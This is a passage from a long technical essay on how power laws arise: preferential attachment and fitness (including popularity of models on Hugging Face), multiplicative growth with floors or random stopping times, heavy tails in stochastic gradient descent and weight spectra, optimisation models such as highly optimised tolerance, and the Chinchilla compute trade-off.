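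The reply also proposed giving each node its own fitness, a fixed ability to attract links. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, developed this into a model in which a node's chance of gaining a link is proportional to its fitness times its degree. Its degree then grows as (t/t₀)^(f/C), where f is its fitness and C depends on the distribution of fitness across nodes. If fitness is uniform between 0 and 1, C is 1.255 and the tail exponent is also about 1.255, with a logarithmic correction.

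With fitness included, a node that joins late can overtake older ones. In a network of a million nodes, a node with fitness 0.3 that joined at step 100 would have about 9 times its initial number of links. One with fitness 0.9 that joined at step 10,000 would have about 27 times. The model therefore answers the objection about age, but it relies on fitness, which nobody observes directly and which can be given whatever distribution fits the data.

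### Fitness without any attachment

When items differ in fitness, power laws may not require preferential attachment. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes a model that includes fitness but no preference for well-connected nodes, and that still produces power laws in some circumstances. Golosovsky showed that, under very general conditions, such a model leads to the same growth equation as preferential attachment, with gains proportional to k + h.

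Suppose web pages gain links at fixed rates that don't depend on how many links they already have, and that these rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 a year. A page with many links after one year probably has a high rate. On average, a page with k links after the first year will gain (k+1)/1.1 in the second, so one with 20 links gains about 19 and one with 2 gains about 2.7. An observer would see average gains proportional to k + 1, as under Price's rule with h = 1, even though existing links had no effect on new ones.

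### Measuring the attachment rate

Testing the growth rule requires data on when each link appeared. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) did the largest direct test on online networks, reported in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*. For each of 47 networks, they counted each node's links among the first 75% to appear, then fitted the number it gained afterwards as a power of that count.

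The attachment exponent q was below 1 in 70% of the networks and above 1 in the rest. It was below 1 for film and product ratings, messages between users, tagging and social networks. It was above 1 for repeated interactions, such as people listening to songs, and for all the Wikipedias, where the links are edits to pages. None of the exponents was exactly 1, but a measured value is unlikely to be. The exponents of the degree distributions also varied widely and showed no clear relation to q.

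The finding that popular items gain links faster is convincing, but the individual exponents are less certain. Because the fit uses logarithms, Kunegis and colleagues added 0.1 to every count of new links to avoid zeros. On a log scale, this makes the step from zero to one new link as large as the step from one to twelve, so a different constant could change q for networks with many inactive nodes.

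Researchers have studied citations more closely. According to Golosovsky, early studies found that attachment was close to proportional, while later studies with more data put q at about 1.25 for both scientific papers and patents. The measured head start is usually about 1, as Price had assumed. But in the basic model, a head start that small makes the exponent a just above 1, while a is near 2 in most measured citation distributions. So although direct measurements seem to roughly support the rule, it doesn't predict the distribution it was meant to explain.

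None of these measurements separates the effects of popularity and fitness. Separating them requires an experiment in which only some people see what is popular. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) cites experiments of this kind in artificial cultural markets, where social signals alone created inequality among items of equal quality.

AI agents also respond to popularity signals. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), groups of 100 agents chose among 114 papers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers get equal attention and 1 when a single paper gets all of it, averaged 0.75 in five groups whose agents chose independently and 0.84 in five groups with social information. With social information, the number of papers chosen by at least one agent fell from about 75 to 53. Most of the inequality was present even without social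 information.

### Popularity on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, is a natural place to look for preferential attachment in AI. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning From the Best* that users can sort models by downloads or likes, which makes popular models easier to find.

Popularity on Hugging Face is extremely concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. It also found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned versions, which are copies that developers have trained further for a particular purpose.

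*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) maps which models derive from which in a network of 685,139 models and 682,785 links. For models with at least five direct derivatives, the number of derivatives was broadly consistent with a power law with a = 0.92. The close fit doesn't rule out a lognormal distribution.

Price's rule, the simplest growth rule, would not produce this exponent. The network has almost exactly one link per model, so the rule would give a = 2, a much lighter tail. No positive head start can bring a below 1 under this rule. Differences in fitness, or attachment that is stronger than proportional, might explain the heavier tail, but we can't tell which from the final distribution.

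Bhandari and colleagues did study growth over time. They fitted the number of fine-tuned versions of each base model with a curve borrowed from research on citations:

c(t) = e^(λF(t)) − 1

Here λ is the model's fitness and F(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages. Differentiating the curve gives a growth rate of λF′(t)(c + 1), which is Price's rule multiplied by fitness and an ageing factor. The curve therefore assumes preferential attachment and does not test it. It fitted most models reasonably well, but many smooth growth curves with three adjustable constants per model would also fit. For a minority of models with sudden jumps, the fitted λ reached 100,000 or more. The eventual number of versions would be e^λ − 1, so these values are meaningless as forecasts.

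Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the attachment rule on Hugging Face. It should be feasible for derivative models, because the site records when each model was created. The main gap is that, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found, every model from before March 2022 carries the same substitute date. These include some of the most reused models, such as GPT-2 and BERT, and Bhandari and colleagues left them out for this reason.

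Downloads are harder to study because Hugging Face publishes totals but no history, so Bhandari and colleagues began recording them daily in September 2024. Many downloads also come from automated software rather than people choosing a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that this inflates the figures for models from before 2023, which could be mistaken for the advantage of age that the basic preferential attachment model predicts.

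Some evidence suggests that differences between models affect their popularity. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that popular models had longer documentation and more code examples. When popularity was measured by downloads, their best classifier would rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time. But they used a single snapshot from February 2026, and developers may well write better documentation for a model because it is already popular.

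The citation measurements above cover scientific papers in general, so they are only an indirect guide to AI papers. Language models may also be changing how citations accumulate, because researchers now use them to write. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* measured which papers eleven language models tend to cite. If many authors rely on models that tend to cite similar papers, those papers will gain citations faster whether or not they already have many. This effect would be hard to distinguish from preferential attachment in citation counts.

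## Multiplicative random growth

In multiplicative random growth, each item grows or shrinks by a random percentage, independently of the others. Adamic and Huberman preferred this kind of explanation for websites.

The economist Robert Gibrat described the basic process around 1930. An item that starts at size X₀ has, after t steps, the size

X = X₀ · F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₜ

where each F is a random factor that doesn't depend on the item's size. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent random terms is approximately normal, provided that their variance is finite. So X is approximately lognormal. Biologists use the process for the growth of organisms and economists for the prices of shares, according to Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*.

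This lognormal never converges to a fixed distribution. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The median then stays at X₀, but the standard deviation of ln X grows as the square root of the number of steps, reaching 1 after 25 steps, 2 after 100 and 4 after 400. The share of items above 100 times the median is about 1 in 480,000 after 25 steps, 1% after 100 and 12.5% after 400. The mean is always finite, but it rises from 1.6 times the median after 25 steps to about 3,000 times after 400.

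Changing this process slightly, by adding a floor, a random amount, or a random stopping time, turns the lognormal into a power law.

### A floor

In 1953, the economist David Champernowne added a floor to random multiplicative growth to explain the distribution of incomes. He divided incomes into classes, with the limits of each class a constant multiple of those of the class below. In his model, people move between classes at random but never fall below the lowest one.

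Suppose the ratio is 1.25, and each year a person moves up one class with probability 0.3, moves down one with probability 0.4, and otherwise stays put. In equilibrium, as many people move up from a class as move down into it from the class above. If pₙ is the share of people in class n, then

0.3 pₙ = 0.4 pₙ₊₁

Each class therefore holds three quarters as many people as the one below it. Whenever income rises by a factor of 1.25, the share of people above it falls to 0.75 of what it was, so 1.25^(−a) = 0.75 and

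a = ln(0.4/0.3) / ln(1.25) = 1.29

Ten classes up, at 9.3 times the minimum income, 5.6% of people remain.

Simkin and Roychowdhury derive the general formula, which replaces 0.4 and 0.3 with the probabilities of moving down and up. It applies only if moving down is more likely than moving up. Otherwise, incomes drift away from the floor and keep spreading, much as in Gibrat's process. The exponent is sensitive to these probabilities. If the chance of moving down were 0.35 instead of 0.4, a would be 0.69 and the mean would be infinite.

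Mitzenmacher describes a process in which income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step. If there is a minimum income, the distribution is a power law with a exactly 1, but without a minimum the same steps give a lognormal.

### An added random amount

In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten analysed a process that multiplies and adds:

X′ = AX + B

A is a random factor and B is a random amount, both drawn afresh at each step. A savings account with random returns and random deposits would behave this way. *Stochastic and Quantum Dynamics of Repulsive Particles* (2021) explains that the outcome depends on the sign of the average of ln A. If that average is negative, X would shrink towards zero without B, but B keeps replenishing it. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* shows that B therefore acts much like a floor.

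The tail exponent depends on A. When X is very large, B hardly matters, so the next value exceeds x if X exceeds x/A. If P(X > x) = c·x^(−a) in equilibrium, then

c·x^(−a) = E[c·(x/A)^(−a)] = c·x^(−a)·E[A^a]

where E means the average over all values of A. This can hold only if

E[A^a] = 1

Champernowne's example satisfies the same condition, because 1.25^a is 4/3 and 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.

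If ln A is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[A^a] = exp(am + a²s²/2), which equals 1 when a = −2m/s². With m = −0.02 and s = 0.2, a is 1, so the tail is heavy enough to make the mean of X infinite, even though the typical factor shrinks X by 2%. Halving s to 0.1 raises a to 4.

X can have a heavy tail even when A and B don't. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* simulates a case with A uniformly distributed between 0.48 and 1.48 and B between 0 and 1. Solving E[A^a] = 1 for these values gives a = 1.47. The heavy tail arises because A sometimes exceeds 1, so a run of large factors can make X very large. If A never exceeds 1 and B has a light tail, X has a light tail too. If B has a heavier tail than the one A would produce, X takes on B's tail.

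The power law also takes time to form. In the lognormal example, ln X grows by about 0.02 per step in the rare runs that reach large sizes, so the power law needs roughly 230 steps to extend to 100 times the typical size. Before then, the tail at that size falls faster than a power law.

### Random stopping times

The remaining change keeps the growth process the same but varies how long it lasts. In *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, Reed pointed out that a survey of incomes mixes people who started work at different times. If the number of people entering the workforce grows at a steady rate λ, the share who have worked for longer than T years is e^(−λT).

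Reed let incomes grow at an average rate μ with random fluctuations of size σ, the continuous version of Gibrat's process. Incomes after a fixed time are lognormal. Incomes after an exponentially distributed time follow what he called the double Pareto distribution, which has a power law on each side of the starting income. Above it, the tail exponent is the positive solution of

½σ²a² + (μ − ½σ²)a − λ = 0

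With μ = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and λ = 0.04, the middle term vanishes and a = √2, or about 1.41. The mean is finite only if λ > μ, that is, if the number of entrants grows faster than the average income. With no randomness (σ = 0), a = λ/μ, which is Yule's result for genera.

The average time at work in this example is 25 years. The table compares the double Pareto distribution with the lognormal that would result if everyone had worked for exactly 25 years.

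| Income relative to starting income | Share above it if everyone has worked 25 years | Share above it if working times vary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 in 7 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 times | 1 in 94 | 1 in 52 |
| 100 times | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 1,350 |

Reed checked the model against the 1998 earnings of American men and the populations of more than 38,000 American settlements. On logarithmic axes, both distributions were roughly straight at the bottom as well as the top. The lower tail is useful evidence because Champernowne's model produces no values below its floor. But a straight-looking plot is weak support, for the reasons given earlier, and Reed didn't test a lognormal against the same data.

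If nobody works for more than 45 years, the far tail of incomes is no heavier than a lognormal's, so the power law holds only up to a cutoff.

Mitzenmacher applied the same idea to the sizes of computer files, which some researchers considered lognormal and others thought followed a power law. In his model, a new file is either written from scratch or made by altering an existing file, which multiplies the size by a random factor. The number of alterations between a file and its original is the random stopping time. It follows a geometric distribution, which gives file sizes a power-law tail.

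### Why the results look alike

As noted earlier, a wide lognormal bends only gently on logarithmic axes. If ln X has standard deviation σ, the slope of the lognormal density at size x is

−1 − ln(x/median)/σ²

With σ = 2, the slope steepens from −1 at the median to −2.7 at 1,000 times the median, but with σ = 4 it reaches only −1.4 at that point. Because σ grows as Gibrat's process runs, the resulting distribution looks more like a power law over time.

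A stretched exponential can come even closer. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, shows that it can match a power law as closely as one likes over any finite range. For example, exp(−100(x^0.01 − 1)) stays within about 10% of 1/x from 1 to 100. Yet it has a finite mean and variance, while the power law has neither.

The processes themselves also differ very little at large sizes. Well above the floor, Champernowne's incomes move exactly as Gibrat's would, and Kesten's added amount is negligible when X is large. The differences are often clearest among small items, but researchers who fit a power law usually discard everything below the smallest size at which it seems to hold, which may include the data that would show whether there is a floor.

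Mitzenmacher doubts that it is possible to settle whether data such as file sizes follow a power law or a lognormal distribution. He suggests that power laws may be the more robust model, since multiplicative growth produces one if it has a lower limit or is observed at a random time. This is a good reason to expect power laws where growth is multiplicative, but limits on age and size are just as common, and they cut the power law off.

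### Stochastic gradient descent

Kesten's process also appears in neural network training. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a random batch of b examples at each step and calculates how the loss on them changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the step size η, also called the learning rate.

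Consider a model with one parameter w that predicts a target y from an input u as uw, with loss ½(uw − y)². The slope of the loss is u(uw − y), so one step on a single example gives

w′ = w − ηu(uw − y) = (1 − ηu²)w + ηuy

This is Kesten's process with A = 1 − ηu² and B = ηuy. Since A can be negative, the condition for the tail exponent becomes E[|A|^a] = 1.

Most steps move w towards the values that fit the data, but a large input makes the step overshoot. If u is normally distributed with variance 1 and η is 2/3, |A| exceeds 1 for about 8% of examples. With these values, the average of A² is exactly 1, so a = 2, the threshold at which the variance becomes infinite, even though the data have no heavy tail.

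Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, worked this out for linear models with d parameters and normally distributed inputs of variance σ². The variance of the parameters becomes infinite when the step size reaches

η = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1))

With 100 parameters and σ² = 1, the threshold is 0.02 for a batch of one, 0.18 for a batch of ten and 1.0 for a batch of a hundred. Below the threshold, the tail is still a power law, but with a above 2. Well above it, training no longer converges. They also proved that a larger batch makes the tail lighter, while more parameters make it heavier. A larger step size or input variance also makes the tail heavier, as long as a is at least 1. Increasing the input variance makes the loss more sharply curved around its minimum.

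*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) reached similar results within days and extended them to nonlinear models and other training methods. Its more general result is that heavy tails arise whenever a step has some minimum chance of increasing the parameters' distance from an optimum by a fixed percentage, however large that distance already is.

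Both teams thought heavy tails might help training, because a network's loss has many separate basins and large random jumps make it easier to escape from poor ones. Small batches and large steps often produce networks that perform better on new data. But changing the batch or step size affects more than the tail, so this correlation doesn't show that heavy tails are the reason.

### What the experiments support

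Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model with 100 parameters, running each setting 1,600 times. As predicted, the estimated exponent fell as η/b rose, sometimes below 1. They then trained small image classifiers and a network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 1 to 10 examples. The exponent varied with η/b in every layer of the small classifiers and in layers 2 to 8 of the larger network, but the larger network's layers 1, 9 and 10 looked normally distributed.

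The evidence from the networks is weaker than that from the linear model. Repeating each run thousands of times would have taken too much compute, so the team treated the parameters within a layer as independent draws from one distribution. A layer could therefore look heavy-tailed just because its parameters had different spreads. The estimator also assumes a family of distributions whose exponent can't exceed 2, so it can't distinguish a light tail from a power law with, for example, a = 3.

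The theory also assumes a constant step size, and the result depends on the training method. When the team replaced stochastic gradient descent with RMSProp, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, most estimates were close to 2 and the heavy tails largely disappeared. Hodgkinson and Mahoney's general framework covers Adam, a widely used method with similar scaling, but they expect that Adam can prevent heavy-tailed fluctuations.

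Researchers also disagree about the source of the heavy tails. Şimşekli and others had earlier proposed that the random error in each gradient is heavy-tailed, which would make B the cause instead of A. But Hodgkinson and Mahoney cite evidence that this error is typically close to normal for large batches. They add that the error could instead be lognormal at fixed parameters. A gradient in a deep network involves a product of many matrices, one for each layer, so Gibrat's argument could apply to it.

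Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) narrowed the claim further in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. They still regard Kesten's process as a well-supported explanation for large fluctuations in gradient size during training, but conclude that, in the form studied so far, it occurs mainly when training is chaotic. They also report that individual weights in modern trained networks are not heavy-tailed, although the theory implies they should be.

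### The spectra of trained weight matrices

Each layer in these networks stores its weights in a matrix W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions, do have a long tail. Together, these eigenvalues are called the matrix's spectrum.

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and the spectrum of a large matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has sharp limits. For a matrix about a third as wide as it is long, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between 0.2 and 2.5 times their average. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that during training a few large eigenvalues separate from the rest, then the upper edge blurs, and in the best-trained networks the spectrum develops a tail that resembles a power law. The tail's exponent is a good indicator of how well a network performs, and it can be calculated without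 the training or test data.

It is uncertain whether these tails are truly heavy. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that a power law with an exponential cutoff can describe weight spectra better than a pure power law.

One of the four explanations they compare is that the weights are independent and heavy-tailed, which would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum. But trained weights are strongly correlated, and individually they don't have heavy tails. Kesten's process has the same problem, because it produces heavy tails in the individual weights. A version that acted on the eigenvalues might avoid this, but nobody has worked one out yet.

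A more popular explanation is that the spectrum comes from the data. Large data sets often have power-law spectra, which a network could inherit as it learns. If the data were the only cause, different network designs trained on the same data should have similar exponents, but they don't. The data may still be one of several causes.

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose instead that the tail comes from structure in the matrix. In an unstructured random matrix, eigenvalues repel one another, so they rarely lie close together and the spectrum stays compact. Structure weakens this repulsion. For example, the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix with independent entries are the entries themselves, so they don't repel at all.

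Their model measures the repulsion with a number κ. When κ is very large, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, and as κ falls, the tail gets heavier. For the matrices that describe a network's learned features, the tail exponent is

a = (κ/2)(1/γ − 1)

where γ is a second constant, between 0 and 1, that sets the shape of the spectrum. With γ = 0.5, a is 2 when κ is 4, and 1 when κ is 2. For the weight matrices themselves, the model gives a power law with an exponential cutoff, in line with the better-fitting description. Neither case requires any individual entry to be heavy-tailed.

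The model reproduced the range of spectra in a small image network trained with different batch sizes, using values of κ from infinity down to 0.001. However, the team chose κ to match each spectrum, so the close fit shows that the model can produce these spectra but does not establish that weaker repulsion caused the tails. A stronger test would be to estimate κ from the structure of a trained matrix and then predict its spectrum.

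## Optimisation under constraints

Power laws can arise without optimisation, through preferential attachment or random growth, but they can also arise when a designer or natural selection makes the best use of a scarce resource, such as effort, money or compute.

### Mandelbrot's efficient language

In 1953 Mandelbrot, who later disputed Simon's account of word frequencies, explained Zipf's law by efficiency. He assumed that every word takes some effort to produce, and that the best language conveys the most information for the effort. If the r-th most common word has frequency pᵣ, the average information per word is the entropy

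H = −Σ pᵣ ln pᵣ

which is high when the next word is hard to predict. If that word costs cᵣ, the average cost is K = Σ pᵣcᵣ. The problem is to find the frequencies that add up to 1 and make K/H, the cost per unit of information, as small as possible.

At the optimum, shifting a little frequency from one word to another leaves K/H unchanged. Raising pᵣ slightly changes K at the rate cᵣ and H at the rate −(ln pᵣ + 1), so the quantity

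cᵣ + (K/H)(ln pᵣ + 1)

must be the same for every word. Its average over all words is K/H, so cᵣ + (K/H) ln pᵣ = 0 and

pᵣ = e^(−hcᵣ), where h = H/K

Frequency therefore falls exponentially with cost c, as e^(−hc), but cost grows only logarithmically with rank. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 26 one-letter words, 676 two-letter words and 17,576 three-letter words. If the most common words are the shortest, the r-th most common word has about ln r/ln 26 letters. If cost rises linearly with length, it has the form c₀ + c₁ ln r, and frequency is proportional to r^(−hc₁), which is a power law.

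The requirement that the frequencies add up to 1 fixes the exponent. Simkin and Roychowdhury solve the optimisation problem for any cost of the space between words. If a space costs as much as a letter, the rank exponent is ln 27/ln 26, or about 1.01. If it costs half as much, the exponent is about 1.06.

### Miller's random typing

The psychologist George Miller got the same result without any optimisation. In *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (1957), he considered text typed by hitting keys at random. The 26 letters are equally likely, and the space bar has a probability of 0.18, about its share in English text.

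Each extra letter then multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each of them 26/0.82, or 31.7, times less likely. The rank exponent is ln 31.7/ln 26 = 1.06, which corresponds to a tail exponent a of 0.94, close to the careful estimate of 0.95 for *Moby Dick*. *Modelling Zipfian Distributions in Language* quotes Miller's conclusion that Zipf's rule follows "without appeal to least effort".

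Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that the random-typing and efficiency explanations are identical. Mandelbrot's entropy formula is exact only for independent symbols, and when all letters take the same effort, using them equally often is most efficient. A monkey typing at random chooses letters independently and equally often. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) likewise finds that random typing is an optimal coding process. The argument from efficiency still fails, because if random typing is efficient, the word frequencies of an efficient language are no evidence that anyone made it efficient.

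The letters don't need equal probabilities either. In *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*, Perline and Perline (2015) divided the total probability among the letters at random and proved that the rank exponent still approaches 1 as the alphabet grows. When the letters have unequal probabilities and word length is limited, the middle of the distribution is approximately lognormal.

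Random typing describes real language poorly. If letters are equally likely, all words of the same length are equally common, and every string of letters counts as a word. In *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes*, Corral and García del Muro (2019) counted about 321 million possible strings of up to six letters, but only 5,081 words of that length occurred at least 10,000 times in a collection of more than 40,000 English books. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*.

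The unused strings are also a problem for Mandelbrot's derivation, which gets its logarithmic cost by counting every possible string, used or not. The derivation needs another reason why the cost of the r-th word should be about ln r.

### Firebreaks and highly optimised tolerance

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a mechanism, highly optimised tolerance, by which good design can cause large failures to follow a power law. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a version in which trees grow on a square grid, one spark lands on the grid, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The spark is much more likely to land in one corner than elsewhere. A planner who knows this adds trees one at a time, each where it most increases the expected number of trees left after the fire.

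The result is a forest of compact patches separated by firebreaks, with smaller patches where sparks are more common. On a 32 by 32 grid, more than 90% of the sites still held a tree after the average fire, and the fire sizes had a power-law tail.

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced this to a budgeting problem. Event i has probability pᵢ. Spending resources rᵢ on it limits the loss to

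lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b)

The planner minimises the expected loss, Σ pᵢlᵢ, with a fixed total of resources. At the optimum, one more unit of resources must save the same amount wherever it goes, or the planner would move it. The saving on event i is b·pᵢ·rᵢ^(−(b+1)), and setting this equal for all events gives

rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b))

lᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(−b/(1+b))

pᵢ ∝ lᵢ^(−(1+1/b))

Geometry determines the value of b. Doubling the length of firebreak in a forest halves the width of the patches and quarters their area, so b = 2. In the optimal layout, an area where fires are eight times rarer gets half as much firebreak, so its fires are four times as large. When a web designer splits a long document into linked files, doubling the number of cuts halves the length of each file, so b = 1.

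The tail is not heavy in one case, when the loss is −ln r instead of a power of r. The solution is then lᵢ = −ln pᵢ, and the probability falls exponentially with the loss. This is Claude Shannon's result on data compression, in which common symbols get short codes, and also Mandelbrot's relation between frequency and cost.

### Which exponent?

If the losses are closely spaced, pᵢ can serve as the density of loss sizes, which gives a density exponent of 1 + 1/b and a = 1/b. Doyle and Carlson compared the predicted curves with data on 130,000 web file transfers (predicted a = 1) and 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land (predicted a = 0.5). Both curves lay close to the data.

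The authors made the comparison by eye, and they concede that nobody had optimised either system as a whole. They think the fit only requires that different forests and websites deviate from the optimum in unrelated ways. They also report that recent fires have about the same exponent as fires from before people intervened, and suggest that natural barriers might act like firebreaks. The similarity could equally mean that planning has little to do with the exponent.

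Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model for a continuous area. The best patch size s at a place with spark density p again satisfies p ∝ s^(−3/2). Suppose that sparks follow a bell curve in both directions around a centre. The chance that a spark lands somewhere with a density below p is then exactly proportional to p, so

P(S > s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

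and a = 1.5. At a distance where sparks are 1,000 times rarer than at the centre, for example, patches are 100 times larger, and one fire in 1,000 starts that far out or farther. The heavy tail comes from sparks whose own distribution has an extremely light tail.

Newman and colleagues confirmed the exponent by simulation, but it is far from the 0.5 of real fires. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle traced the discrepancy to how finely the firebreaks divide the area. In a one-dimensional model, they found a = 2 for small events, where firebreaks are dense, and a = 1 for large events, where they are sparse. They add that the sparse case matches the budgeting model only if the data come from many systems, because a single system has too few large patches to fill in the tail.

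Simkin and Roychowdhury object that Carlson and Doyle derive a power law only by assuming three others. The first relates the cost of a fire to its size, the second relates the firebreaks to the fire's size, and the third describes how many sites have each level of risk. The third assumption is unnecessary, because it follows from a bell curve of sparks on a plane. Simkin and Roychowdhury themselves also show that any distribution of risk that doesn't vanish near zero gives a power law, though with a different exponent.

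| Forest fires | a |
|---|---|
| Doyle and Carlson's budgeting model | 0.5 |
| Carlson and Doyle's simulations, as Newman and colleagues report them | about 1 |
| Newman and colleagues, bell curve of sparks | 1.5 |
| Simkin and Roychowdhury, number of sites levels off as risk approaches zero | 3 |
| Real fires | about 0.5 |

These exponents range from ones that give an infinite mean to ones that give a finite variance, so a match with any one of them is weak evidence for the mechanism. A better test is how the exponent changes with dimension. Optimised systems should have lighter tails in fewer dimensions, while models of critical cascades, in which one failure sets off others, predict the opposite. Californian brush fires burn in rugged terrain, which breaks up the land and makes it effectively less than two-dimensional. Doyle and Carlson found that the sizes of these fires fit a = 1 instead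 of 0.5. This supports optimisation, but it is only one comparison between two kinds of landscape.

### Fragility

An optimised system is efficient against the hazards its designer expected but can do badly against others. In a forest designed with firebreaks, for example, one missing piece of firebreak joins two patches, so fire can spread between them. Such a small change makes no difference to the distribution of fires in a randomly planted forest.

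A change in where sparks land is worse. In the bell-curve forest, cut off at the distance where patches are 100 times larger than at the centre, the average fire burns 2.7 times the area of the smallest patch. If sparks instead land evenly across the same forest, the average rises to 21.5 times, because the large patches at the edge then burn in proportion to their area.

Misjudging a rare risk has a similar effect. With b = 2, the resources allocated to an event grow as the cube root of its estimated probability. A planner who thinks an event is 1,000 times less likely than it is will allocate about a tenth of the right amount to it, and the loss will be about 100 times larger than it should be.

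Carlson and Doyle give power grids, computer networks and the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket as examples of this combination of robustness and fragility. They regard the power law as the least important feature of such systems. They suggest testing a system by making a small change, such as replacing a carefully arranged part with a random one, and seeing whether performance collapses. This test is more informative than the event sizes alone, but it requires access to the system.

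### A planner who fears disasters

Minimising the expected loss treats one fire that burns half the forest as no worse than fifty fires that each burn 1%. Newman and colleagues asked what happens if the planner thinks it is worse. They gave an outcome in which a share s of the forest burns the value

u(s) = (1 − s)^k / k

With k = 1, this is the original problem. A lower k means more aversion to large losses, and if k is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. For the bell curve of sparks, their solution gives

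P(S > s) ∝ s^(−3/2) · (1 − s)^(1−k)

The second factor cuts off the tail. With k = −5, it is 0.53 for fires that burn more than a tenth of the forest, 1/64 for more than half, and about 1/16,000 for more than four fifths.

This protection reduced the average yield only slightly. On a 128 by 128 grid, the yield fell from 0.904 with k = 1 to 0.900 with k = −3 and 0.888 with k = −5. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models. They also expect the cautious design to cope better with mistakes, since a mistake that joins two patches leads to a smaller fire when the patches are smaller.

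A heavy tail shows at most that something minimised the average loss, which people who dread disasters would not choose to do. Newman and colleagues suggest that evolution might do so, since it could favour yield alone, although cautious designs may survive longer. With a cautious planner, the area burned no longer has a heavy tail, but the harm as the planner values it still follows a power law, with a = 1.2 when k = −5.

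### Networks built by trade-offs

Fabrikant, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed in 2002 that a trade-off also produces the internet's many poorly connected nodes and few well-connected ones. Each new node appears at a random place and makes one link. It chooses the link that minimises a weighted sum of the link's length and the number of steps from the new node to the centre of the network, as *Preferential compactness of networks* describes the rule. Hubs of many sizes can form only at intermediate weights. Every node links straight to the centre when length has hardly any weight, and when only length matters, every node links to its nearest neighbour and no node gets very many links.

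The trade-off model needs no preference for popular nodes, but according to *Degree Distribution of Competition-Induced Preferential Attachment Graphs*, its degree distribution is not a power law in the standard sense. The same paper shows that a different trade-off can produce preferential attachment, which produces a power law with a cutoff, so the two explanations can be compatible. *An integrated model of traffic, geography and economy in the Internet* (2008) compared both models with a map of the networks that make up the internet. The error was 11% for the trade-off model, whose tail was too heavy, and 4% for Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment model, whose tail was too light.

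### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

The developers of a language model also have a fixed budget to divide. With compute C, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible loss is

A/N^α + B/D^β

and the constraint is C = 6ND. Increasing N by 1% means reducing D by 1%. This lowers the first term by α% and raises the second by β%, so at the optimum

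α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Since the two terms keep a constant ratio, the reducible loss falls at the same rate as either of them:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The reciprocal of the compute exponent is the sum of the reciprocals of α and β, so the compute exponent is smaller than either. With the values that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained from Hoffmann's runs, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, it is 0.178. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 3.4, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that both exponents are one third, which would make the compute exponent one sixth.

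The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues also give the best model for a given compute budget. For Chinchilla's budget, that model has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that Hoffmann's team used. The table shows how the reducible loss changes if developers start from that optimum and use a thousand times the compute.

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss divided by |
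|---|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | × 1,000 | × 1 | 1.9 |
| All on tokens | × 1 | × 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Optimal split | × 35 | × 29 | 3.4 |

If only one quantity grows, the term for the other stays where it is and soon makes up most of the reducible loss.

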